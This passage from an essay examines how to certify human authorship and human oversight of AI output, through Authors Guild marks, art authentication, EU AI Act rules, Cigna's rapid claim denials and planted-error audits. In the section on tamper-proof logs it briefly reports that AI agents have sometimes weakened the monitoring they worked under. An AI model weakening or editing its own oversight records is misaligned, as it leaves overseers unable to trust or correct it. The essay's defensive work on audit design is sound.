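The example also supports a worry that Friedman reports from another author, who asked whether shoppers would assume unmarked books were AI products. People wrote only 30 of the 66 unmarked books (45%), so some suspicion would be reasonable, but shoppers would also suspect the 30 honest authors who hadn't registered.

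Friedman doubts that authors are honest enough for this to work. After talking to small presses that use Pangram, she suspects that between a quarter and a half of their contracted books, especially nonfiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. She calls this a hunch, and some of those books may fall within the permitted uses. She worries less about scammers than about ordinary authors who persuade themselves that their own use is acceptable. One of her readers adds that, on a long project, an author may not remember whether a model fixed a paragraph in the third draft, or know whether an early editor used one. Threatening such authors with a lawsuit won't help much, because they don't think they are lying.

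Writer Beware argues instead that a certificate based on a promise misleads the public even if every author is honest, because buyers will assume somebody checked. Lit Hub's article suggests this fear is justified. It says authors submit their work for third-party verification, when in fact the third party verifies only the authors' identity. If a literary news site can misunderstand the scheme, many book buyers probably will too. "The author has signed a statement that a person wrote this book" would be a less attractive but more accurate label.

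The Guild's comparison with ordinary publishing contracts is also imperfect, because undisclosed AI writing may be harder to detect than plagiarism. An author who plagiarises breaks a similar warranty, but anyone who has read the original book may notice. An AI-written chapter may have no original outside the author's chat history.

### When lying pays

A threatened penalty deters people only if they think they might get caught. Let *G* be what an author gains from a false claim, *p* the probability of getting caught, and *F* everything the author then loses, including the gain itself. Lying pays on average if

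*G* > *p* × *F*

Suppose an author who gets caught has to give back the gain and also pay a penalty. The table shows how high the probability of getting caught must be to make lying unprofitable. All amounts are illustrative, though the larger penalty is in the range Rasenberger mentions.

| Gain from the false claim | With a $10,000 penalty | With a $200,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4.8% | 0.25% |
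| $20,000 | 67% | 9.1% |
| $2 million | 99.5% | 91% |

If there were a 10% chance that somebody reported the book, a 20% chance that the Guild then pursued the case and a 25% chance that it could prove the author had lied, the overall chance of getting caught would be 0.5%. That would be enough to deter lying in only one of the six cases, the one with the small gain and the large penalty.

The cost of lawsuits makes the larger penalty less likely. Rasenberger says that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no fund for litigation. Even if the Guild had charged the $10 fee for all 5,000 titles, it would have collected only $50,000. Asking Amazon to remove a book is much cheaper and probably a more realistic threat. Still, the licence gives the Guild a legal right that a publisher's suspicion does not. In an American lawsuit, the Guild could demand the author's drafts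 and AI chat history, so a declaration can lead to process evidence in the few cases that are litigated.

False claims may also be easier to discover than the critics assume. Whitcomb argues in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (2026) that outsiders with a detector already catch people who present AI writing as their own. This is most plausible for long, unedited text. The consequences can be far worse than losing a logo. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of Thélyson Orélien's novel over undisclosed AI use, after his Canadian publisher had dropped him.

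But an author who hides AI use risks that kind of exposure with or without a mark. Only the extra risk from signing a false declaration matters to the decision to sign, and that extra risk may be small.

At present the gain is probably small too. Friedman knows of no study showing that certified books sell better, and publishers have not seemed eager to certify them. The marks may therefore be fairly reliable now because they are worth little. If publishers began to require one before paying a $2 million advance like the one Falade was offered, the last row of the table would apply, and no realistic chance of discovery would be enough to deter false claims.

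The calculation leaves out conscience, which probably keeps more authors honest than the Guild's lawyers do. The novelist Coral Hart, who drafts her books with AI, advises other authors not to disclose such use. Some people who would follow that advice and keep quiet would still not sign a false licence, because signing means lying to a named organisation.

### Organic grain and other credence goods

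Buyers of organic food have a similar problem, since an organic carrot may look and taste like any other. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for such products in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before buying it and the taste of a tinned soup afterwards, but cannot easily judge a credence quality even after using the product. One of their examples is an operation to remove an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. Human authorship is also a credence quality, because readers can judge a novel's plot for themselves but cannot easily tell whether a person wrote it.

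Organic certifiers check how food is produced rather than relying on its taste or the farmer's promise. Under American rules, a farmer submits a plan that covers the fields, the seeds and every substance used on them, and an inspector visits at least once a year. The inspector traces products back through the farm's records and compares the amount sold with the amount the land could have produced. Certifiers must also test samples from at least 5% of the operations they certify each year. Kosher certification is similar. An agency approves a factory's ingredients and sends a supervisor, often unannounced. Some kitchens have a supervisor present whenever they operate.

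Certified producers can still commit fraud. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer with certified organic fields, sold conventional grain as organic from 2010 to 2017. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme involved at least $142 million in grain sales. A federal judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison in 2019. Constant's certified fields were real, but most of the grain he sold as organic did not qualify, much as Beltracchi attached a real catalogue entry to a painting of his own. Comparing sales with acreage is a good way to expose this kind of fraud, but Constant's scheme lasted seven years.

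Writing is harder to inspect than farming. Fertiliser suppliers keep invoices, and a field can produce only so much grain. A chatbot may be free, and the company that runs it won't show a certifier its customers' conversations. The Guild's limit of ten titles a year, which authors can exceed only with permission, works a little like the acreage check. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026) describes Hart's output, about one book every 40 hours. The limit would keep nearly all of those books out of the scheme even if Hart were willing to lie, but it would not stop somebody who produced one AI novel a year.

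The Guild could also copy the 5% rule by auditing a random sample of registered books. Scanning 250 of 5,000 titles would cost $16,250 at Verify My Writing's listed price. If a scan flagged a book, the Guild could ask its author for drafts or an interview instead of treating the score as proof. If the audit exposed half of the false claims it examined, a liar's chance of getting caught would rise by about 2.5 percentage points. With a $200,000 penalty, that would deter someone who stood to gain $500 but not someone who stood to gain $20,000. Most honest authors would never have to show their drafts, which should make the audit more acceptable to people who share Degen's dislike of surveillance.

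### Who answers for the book

Some institutions care more about who takes responsibility for a text than about who wrote it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. Human authors are responsible for the whole text, including any parts that a tool produced, and should disclose how they used it. Schnell's paper on detection, which a model partly drafted, fits this approach. Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers took a similar approach, rejecting an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopting a model contract that requires disclosure.

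It is much easier to certify that someone takes responsibility for a text than that a person wrote it. A claim of authorship is about the past, and a stranger may be unable to check it. When someone commits to answer for a text, a publisher mainly needs to know who they are and whether they can keep that commitment. For a medical handbook, this commitment is arguably more useful than proof of authorship. A reader harmed by a wrong dosage would want someone who had checked the figure and could be held liable, and would gain little from learning that a person had typed it.

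A signature may mean little if the signer has barely read the text. Hart says she writes the concept, characters and outline herself, has AI produce drafts and edits, and employs a human proofreader to look for errors and "AI tells". Those checks may be adequate for a romance, but few readers would accept a medical handbook prepared in 40 hours. Hart also uses 21 pen names, so an unhappy reader may not know whom to blame, although a publisher or retailer could hold the author's real name.

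Accepting responsibility for a text is no substitute for writing it when people are paying for human work or assessing the writer's ability. A student who accepts full responsibility for a model's essay has still not shown that they can write one. The actress and author Harriet Walter, in an endorsement on the Books By People website, says she needs to know whether her reading comes "from another human heart, or from an artificial brain". She cannot learn that from a guarantee that somebody will correct the mistakes. A false statement about who wrote a book also remains false even if the author accepts responsibility for the book.

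## Certifying that a human supervised the work

Checking a medical handbook leaves even less trace in the text than writing one. If a model drafts a page correctly and a pharmacist studies it and agrees, the page goes to the printer unchanged, just as it would if nobody had checked it.

The formula for the smallest possible error shows how little an inspector can learn from the page. Let *q* be the probability that a reviewer changes the machine's output. Reviewed and unreviewed outputs can differ only through such changes, so the total variation distance between them is at most *q*. For an inspector who sees one output, and who starts out thinking it equally likely that somebody reviewed it or that nobody did, the error rate is therefore

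*R* ≥ ½(1 − *q*)

Suppose a program recommends whether to pay insurance claims and gets 2% of them wrong. A conscientious reviewer catches half of the mistakes and leaves everything else alone. Then *q* is 1%, and the inspector is wrong at least 49.5% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. If the program improves until only 0.2% of its recommendations are wrong, the figure rises to 49.95%, because the reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and so leaves less evidence in the output.

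An organisation that keeps the program's recommendation beside each final decision can learn more. The reviewer in the example should change about ten decisions in every 1,000, and the chance of changing none is about one in 23,000. But this comparison depends on knowing the program's error rate. If only 0.1% of the recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would change none of 1,000 decisions about 60% of the time. A lazy reviewer who knows that somebody counts the changes can also alter a few decisions at random.

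### What a reviewer needs

Certifying oversight means claiming that a person took part, saw the case, had enough time to examine it, knew enough to recognise a mistake, and could have changed or stopped the result. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, an expert with full authority may see only a one-line summary, or a clerk may have the whole file and plenty of time but no right to overrule the computer.

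| Part of oversight | Possible evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Login, badge or signature | Somebody else using the account |
| Information | Log of the documents the reviewer opened | An open document that nobody read |
| Time | Times of opening and approval | A window left open during a phone call |
| Competence | Qualifications, results on test cases | Weakness on other kinds of case |
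| Power | Past decisions that the reviewer reversed | A formal right that nobody dares to use |

Time is the easiest of these to measure, but it is much better evidence against a claim of oversight than for one. Most people need about five minutes to read a 1,200-word report, so a reviewer who approves one after 20 seconds has not read it, while a reviewer who takes five minutes has only had enough time to read it.

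### Warhol and the New Jersey printer

Artists who employ printers face similar questions about supervision. In 1964 Andy Warhol made a series of self-portraits in his studio by silk-screening, which means pushing paint through a mesh that carries an image, in this case one copied from a sheet of transparent film called an acetate. In 1965 Warhol lent the acetates to a magazine publisher, Richard Ekstract, in exchange for the use of video equipment. Ekstract took them to Norgus, a commercial printing firm in New Jersey, which made a new screen and printed about ten more portraits, all on red backgrounds. Both sides in the later dispute accept that Warhol was not present for the printing.

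The Andy Warhol Art Authentication Board twice stamped "DENIED" on one of the red portraits, which belonged to the collector Joe Simon-Whelan. The board also decided that another, inscribed to Warhol's dealer Bruno Bischofberger, was not Warhol's work, even though Warhol had "signed, dedicated and dated" it.

Richard Dorment, the Daily Telegraph's art critic, called that statement "sublime idiocy" in The New York Review of Books. He cited Paul Morrissey, Warhol's manager, who said Warhol had telephoned the printer with detailed instructions about colours and inks. Sam Green, who curated Warhol's exhibition in Philadelphia that October, recalled that Warhol had pushed to include a red portrait because it lacked his personal touch. Rainer Crone, who compiled the first full catalogue of Warhol's work in 1970, swore that Warhol had chosen Bischofberger's picture for the cover.

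Reva Wolf, an art historian whom the Warhol foundation had paid as an expert witness, defended the board in a letter to The New York Review of Books. The studio portraits are on linen and have varied backgrounds and some hand-painting. The Norgus ones are on cotton, look alike, and have an odd blank border because the canvases were too big for the image. Wolf knew of no other paintings that Warhol had sent out for others to make in that period. She discounted the signature because Warhol would sign almost anything, and asked whether his name on a dinner roll would make him the baker. But Warhol also dated the painting and dedicated it to his dealer, which suggests that he was not just giving an autograph.

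The evidence about Warhol's instructions is weaker than Dorment allows. Comenas, in *Andy Warhol*, points out that nobody has found paperwork about the red portraits in Warhol's archive. Herman Meyers, who arranged the printing, remembered Warhol giving instructions by telephone and in writing on the acetates. But he did not make clear whether he had heard the calls himself, and the writing could have been left over from the 1964 series. Meyers was recalling events from 37 years earlier, and he remembered seven portraits when there were at least ten.

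One of the printers, Norgus partner Gus Hunkele, signed two statements. In June 2003 he declared that he had never communicated with Warhol or anyone acting for him. In January 2004 he explained that he had been out on a service call when Ekstract arrived with the film, colour swatches and Warhol's instructions, and that the board had written the earlier statement for him to sign. Wolf replies that the two statements do not conflict, since Hunkele himself had not dealt with Warhol. Wolf may be right, but the episode is still a good reason to ask witnesses an open question before giving them a prepared text to sign.

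Warhol was certainly competent to supervise the printing, and he could have rejected the results. There is reasonable evidence that he sent instructions, but none of these witnesses describes him seeing a proof before Norgus printed the rest. He later approved at least one picture by signing it. If an artist only has to authorise a work and accept the result, the signed portrait has a strong claim to be a Warhol. If the artist must supervise the printing while it happens, none of the red portraits qualifies. The foundation has not followed the stricter rule in its own catalogue, where it accepts 100 Brillo Boxes that a Californian firm made for a museum without Warhol's direct supervision. Warhol had authorised those boxes in a letter, and the red portraits have no such document. But Dorment adds that the catalogue lists sixteen extra boxes that Warhol had apparently not authorised.

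No court settled the matter. Simon-Whelan dropped his lawsuit in November 2010, after the foundation had spent $7 million on its defence.

Simon-Whelan owned another signed canvas, with real dollar bills attached. Comenas reports that the signature was genuine. But the bills bore the name of a Treasury secretary who took office in September 1988, nineteen months after Warhol died, so somebody else must have attached them. Warhol's signature was evidence only of what was on the canvas when he signed it.

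### Signatures on blank paper

Salvador Dalí signed blank sheets of paper for other people to print pictures on later. In 1974 French police stopped a truck heading into Andorra and found 40,000 sheets, each blank except for his signature. Appraiser Workshops' *Dali Prints* (2017) reproduces an Artsy article about the practice, which began as a way to speed up printing. A signed sheet alone was worth about $40. Dalí could reportedly sign 1,800 sheets an hour, with one assistant sliding paper in front of him and another pulling it away. The signatures were real, but they are not evidence that he approved the pictures.

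Nobody knows how many sheets Dalí signed. His former secretary John Peter Moore, who had taken a 10% commission on the contracts he arranged, put the number at 350,000 in 1985. That would have taken about 194 hours at the reported speed, so it is physically possible. But Moore is not a good witness. The Independent reports that a Spanish court later found him guilty of doctoring one of Dalí's paintings. The Art Newspaper's *Cache of Dalí fakes found in warehouses owned by John Peter Moore* (2000) reports that police found eighty copper engraving plates there that should have been destroyed. Enrique Zepeda, who works with the appraiser Bernard Ewell, estimates that between 40,000 and 60,000 signed sheets reached the market.

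The larger number suited forgers. Dalí was ill and almost never appeared in public in the 1980s, yet new signed prints kept arriving. When customers asked how, publishers told them that he had signed the paper before he fell ill. Ewell says that most of these prints did not have a real signature, and that he proved this repeatedly in court. Zepeda thinks the rumours helped forgers more than the sheets did. A buyer who had heard about the blank paper could explain a suspicious print by assuming that Dalí had signed the sheet without seeing the picture, and might then forget to ask whether he had signed it at all.

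Ewell and Zepeda are partners, so their opinions are not independent, but some physical evidence supports them. The Hustle's *Why Salvador Dalí is the most faked artist in the world* describes how Ewell learned from an employee of Arjomari, a French manufacturer whose paper many forgers used, that the firm had changed its main watermark in 1980. Dalí swore in 1986 that he had not signed any work since 1980, and that even in that year he had signed only things like contracts and cheques. If that is true, a "pre-signed" print with the new watermark must be a fake. The old watermark proves much less, because forgers could buy old stock. In 1991 federal agents raided a family business on Long Island and seized about 50,000 supposed Dalís. Ewell examined some of them and found that all were forgeries.

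A witness to the signing may not settle the question either. The Art Newspaper reported in 2012 that a woman had paid more than $39,000 for two Dalí prints from the Park West gallery. The gallery's lawyer said that a witness had sworn to seeing Dalí sign them, but the Dalí expert Robert Descharnes concluded that Dalí had signed neither. Even a truthful witness would need to remember whether the sheets already had pictures on them when Dalí signed.

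The artist's foundation now has written rules for deciding which prints count as his. For a limited edition, the Fundació Gala-Salvador Dalí (2026) requires proof that:

- the edition is based on an original work by Dalí
- he signed a contract with the publisher
- the size and materials are those he authorised
- the printing took place under his supervision
- the numbering matches the print run

These conditions guard against different frauds. If a contract allows 200 copies and two owners both have number 57, somebody has printed at least one extra. But the contract could be genuine and the numbers correct even if Dalí never visited the workshop. Only the fourth condition concerns that, and the rules don't specify what would prove it. The rules also treat a handwritten signature as a sign that the artist took part in the printing and approved the result, an especially risky assumption with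 Dalí.

For sculpture, the Fundació Gala-Salvador Dalí (2014) limits an original edition to eight casts and four artist's proofs, and checks that any foundry stamp matches the foundry that made the edition. It generally values casts made after Dalí's death less highly, because he could not supervise them or declare them finished. Yet its revised list of conditions for these posthumous casts, dated July 2025, requires that they were made during Dalí's lifetime and under his supervision. Presumably someone copied these requirements from the list for earlier casts, and the reviewer missed the error.

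### European rules on human review

The European Union's AI Act contains process rules for supervising "high-risk" systems, such as programs that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text, requires that the people assigned to oversee such a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

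The article covers information, competence and power in some form, but it sets no minimum time for a decision. Much of it concerns what overseers are able to do, and a highly trained reviewer with a working stop button can still approve everything without reading it.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for some biometric systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. European or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses, if they consider it disproportionate. Article 12 requires the system's log to identify the people who verified the match and to record the start and end of each use, the database searched and the input that produced the match.

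An auditor knows from these names whom to question, but not whether the two checks were separate. Suppose each checker, working alone, misses 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and agrees, the pair still misses 30%. Better software would hide the first verdict until the second person had entered one, and would log when each verdict was entered.

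The high-risk rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Another part of the Act, Article 50(4), already gives publishers a reason to claim human oversight. Since 2 August 2026, it has required a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A transitional period for older AI systems ended on 2 December.

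The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by somebody with relevant knowledge, including at least fact-checking. Spell-checking, cursory approval, review by another AI and merely having an editorial policy do not count. An unreviewed, self-published AI book on climate change needs a label, while an AI-written fantasy novel does not, because it is not meant to inform anyone. If an AI system makes substantive changes after an editor has approved a text, the text loses its exemption from labelling.

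These standards are demanding, but publishers have to keep much less evidence than they might suggest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have formally assessed it as adequate for that purpose. News organisations that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must record the role and contact details of the person who holds editorial responsibility, along with that person's identity, and outline the procedures and staff they use for review. The code explicitly exempts them from documenting individual reviews.

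A publisher could therefore follow the code and still have no record that anyone read a particular article. That may be a fair compromise for a small website, and the label is a modest obligation. A certificate for one article would need the reviewer's name, the time of approval and a fingerprint of the approved text to rule out later changes by an AI.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PXDX to check the tests and treatments on a claim against those the company considered appropriate for the diagnosis. If they did not match, a company doctor signed the refusal. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told reporters from ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. In March 2023 the two outlets reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2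 seconds on each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures and denied nobody care, because the review took place after treatment. This response addresses the harm to patients, who might still have to pay the bill, but does not show that doctors reviewed the claims. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, the average time per claim, and some decisions could have been even quicker. If one claim in a hundred got a minute, the others averaged about 0.6 seconds each.

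The best defence of such a system is that somebody could have supervised it earlier. A doctor might have spent weeks deciding which tests suit which diagnoses, and that could be a sensible use of the doctor's time when the mismatches are simple. But a signature on each refusal suggests that the doctor reviewed the claim, when the doctor would have reviewed only the list of tests and diagnoses.

Giving reviewers more time does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were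 82% and 46%. A log could have documented that these radiologists were present and qualified, had the images in front of them and were free to disagree, without revealing how often they deferred to a bad suggestion.

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with written work. They gave 20 primary-care doctors a set of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor addressed all four, and the group sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. The simulation was small and involved no real patients. The doctors might have taken more care in their own clinics, though they might also have been busier there.

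### Rounds that nobody made

Guards and plant operators also have to certify that they checked something, usually by signing a sheet at fixed intervals. On the night of 9 August 2019, two guards at a federal jail in New York signed forms stating that they had counted the prisoners and made the required rounds. Jeffrey Epstein, a financier awaiting trial for sex trafficking, died in his cell that night. Prosecutors said video from the unit showed no officer making a count or a round between about 10.30 p.m. and 6.30 a.m. The guards had sat at a desk near Epstein's cell, used the internet, and appeared to be asleep for about two hours.

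In 2021 both guards admitted falsifying the records, under an agreement that led prosecutors to drop the charges. The forms alone would probably not have exposed them, because a sheet with a signature for every round looks the same whether or not the guards made the rounds, and takes a minute to fake. The video exposed them because they did not control it, just as John Drewe did not control the second catalogue that exposed him. They were also caught partly by luck, since many of the jail's cameras were not recording at the time.

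Electronic door records can serve the same purpose. In 1992 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned power companies about workers at several plants who had logged inspections they never made. Door records showed that the workers had not entered the areas concerned. This method works well for catching people who never enter an area, but it cannot catch someone who walks through without inspecting anything.

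A reviewer of machine decisions works at a screen, so a record of which files the reviewer opened can serve as evidence of supervision. The record should come from the document store rather than the review program, where one click can generate the whole history. If a reviewer claims to have read 40 medical files in a morning but the store sent out only three, someone should ask about the other 37.

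### Planted errors

Records can show that reviewers opened a file, and supervisors can plant errors to test whether they would have noticed a problem in it. Airport security has long used this method. Software adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, the screener reports it or misses it, and the program then reveals that it was a test. For machine decisions, a supervisor could insert known mistakes among the recommendations, record which ones the reviewer catches, and correct any the reviewer misses before they affect anybody.

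The results also give an estimate of how many real errors got through. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed the calculation for software bugs in the early 1970s. If reviewers catch *k* of *m* planted errors, and also find *n* real ones, the total number of real errors is roughly

*N* ≈ *n* × *m* ÷ *k*

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors (80%) and find 12 real ones, the estimated total is 15 real errors, so about three remain. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange because nobody knows what the undiscovered errors look like. A perfect score on a small test also proves little about either reviewers or detectors.

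Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who review the output of a very accurate machine also rarely see an error. Planting a few gives them more to find, though the error rate stays far below half.

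A reviewer's record of catching planted errors is weak evidence of how they handled any particular case, much as Ana's supervised essay could not prove who wrote her homework. A reviewer who catches nine in ten planted errors may still have approved the disputed claim without checking it properly. Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests if the planted errors are cruder than real ones or always arrive on the same day of the week.

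Reviewers can now also pass by pasting each recommendation into a second AI model and copying its verdict. If that model is good, it will catch the planted errors and many real ones. An organisation that only wants fewer mistakes might welcome this, but its certificate would be false. The Commission's guidelines do not count automated review as human review, and neither would most people who read "a human checked this". To detect or prevent such copying, the organisation would have to ask reviewers to explain some of their decisions in person, or have them work on locked-down computers, as in an exam.

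### Records beyond the reviewer's reach

The company, like the reviewer, might falsify an oversight log, since it may prefer a record that shows careful review, particularly once a customer sues. AI agents with wide access to a computer system have sometimes weakened the monitoring they worked under, so a supervised system should not be able to edit its own log either.

One precaution is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts additions but no changes or deletions. Neither the reviewer nor the AI system should have an account that can alter that machine's settings. If the company runs the machine, its administrators can still tamper with it. To guard against this, the company can use a hash chain, as some writing logs do, and regularly deposit the chain's latest fingerprint with an outsider, such as a regulator or auditor.

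Tamper-evident storage is most useful for entries that don't come from the reviewer's own statement, such as which files the document store released and how the reviewer responded to planted errors. It would not have made the jail's forms true. Logging the machine's recommendation before the reviewer sees it also helps, because otherwise somebody could insert a bad recommendation afterwards to make a correct decision look like a human correction.

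In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested using such records for weapons. They wanted a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Such a ban is hard to verify because a strike ordered by a distant operator may look the same from the ground as one chosen by a computer. Under their proposal, armed forces would record each engagement, including what the operator saw and did, and give a cryptographic fingerprint of the record to the organisation overseeing the treaty. The record itself would stay secret, but if another country alleged that a machine had attacked on its own, inspectors could ask for that one record and check it against the fingerprint.

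The proposal gives inspectors evidence without making armies publish everything they do. A government could still stage a recording before it lodged the fingerprint, so the deadline for lodging it would have to be short. It could also leave out an engagement, so inspectors would need an independent count of the attacks, perhaps from the number of missiles used, much as the Dalí foundation compares the numbers on prints with the agreed print run.

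A government might also submit complete and honest records of an operator who approved every target two seconds after the computer proposed it. Inspectors could then see how much time and information the operator had. Whether that amounted to human control would depend on a minimum the countries had agreed on beforehand, and a military that values speed has a strong reason to keep that minimum low.
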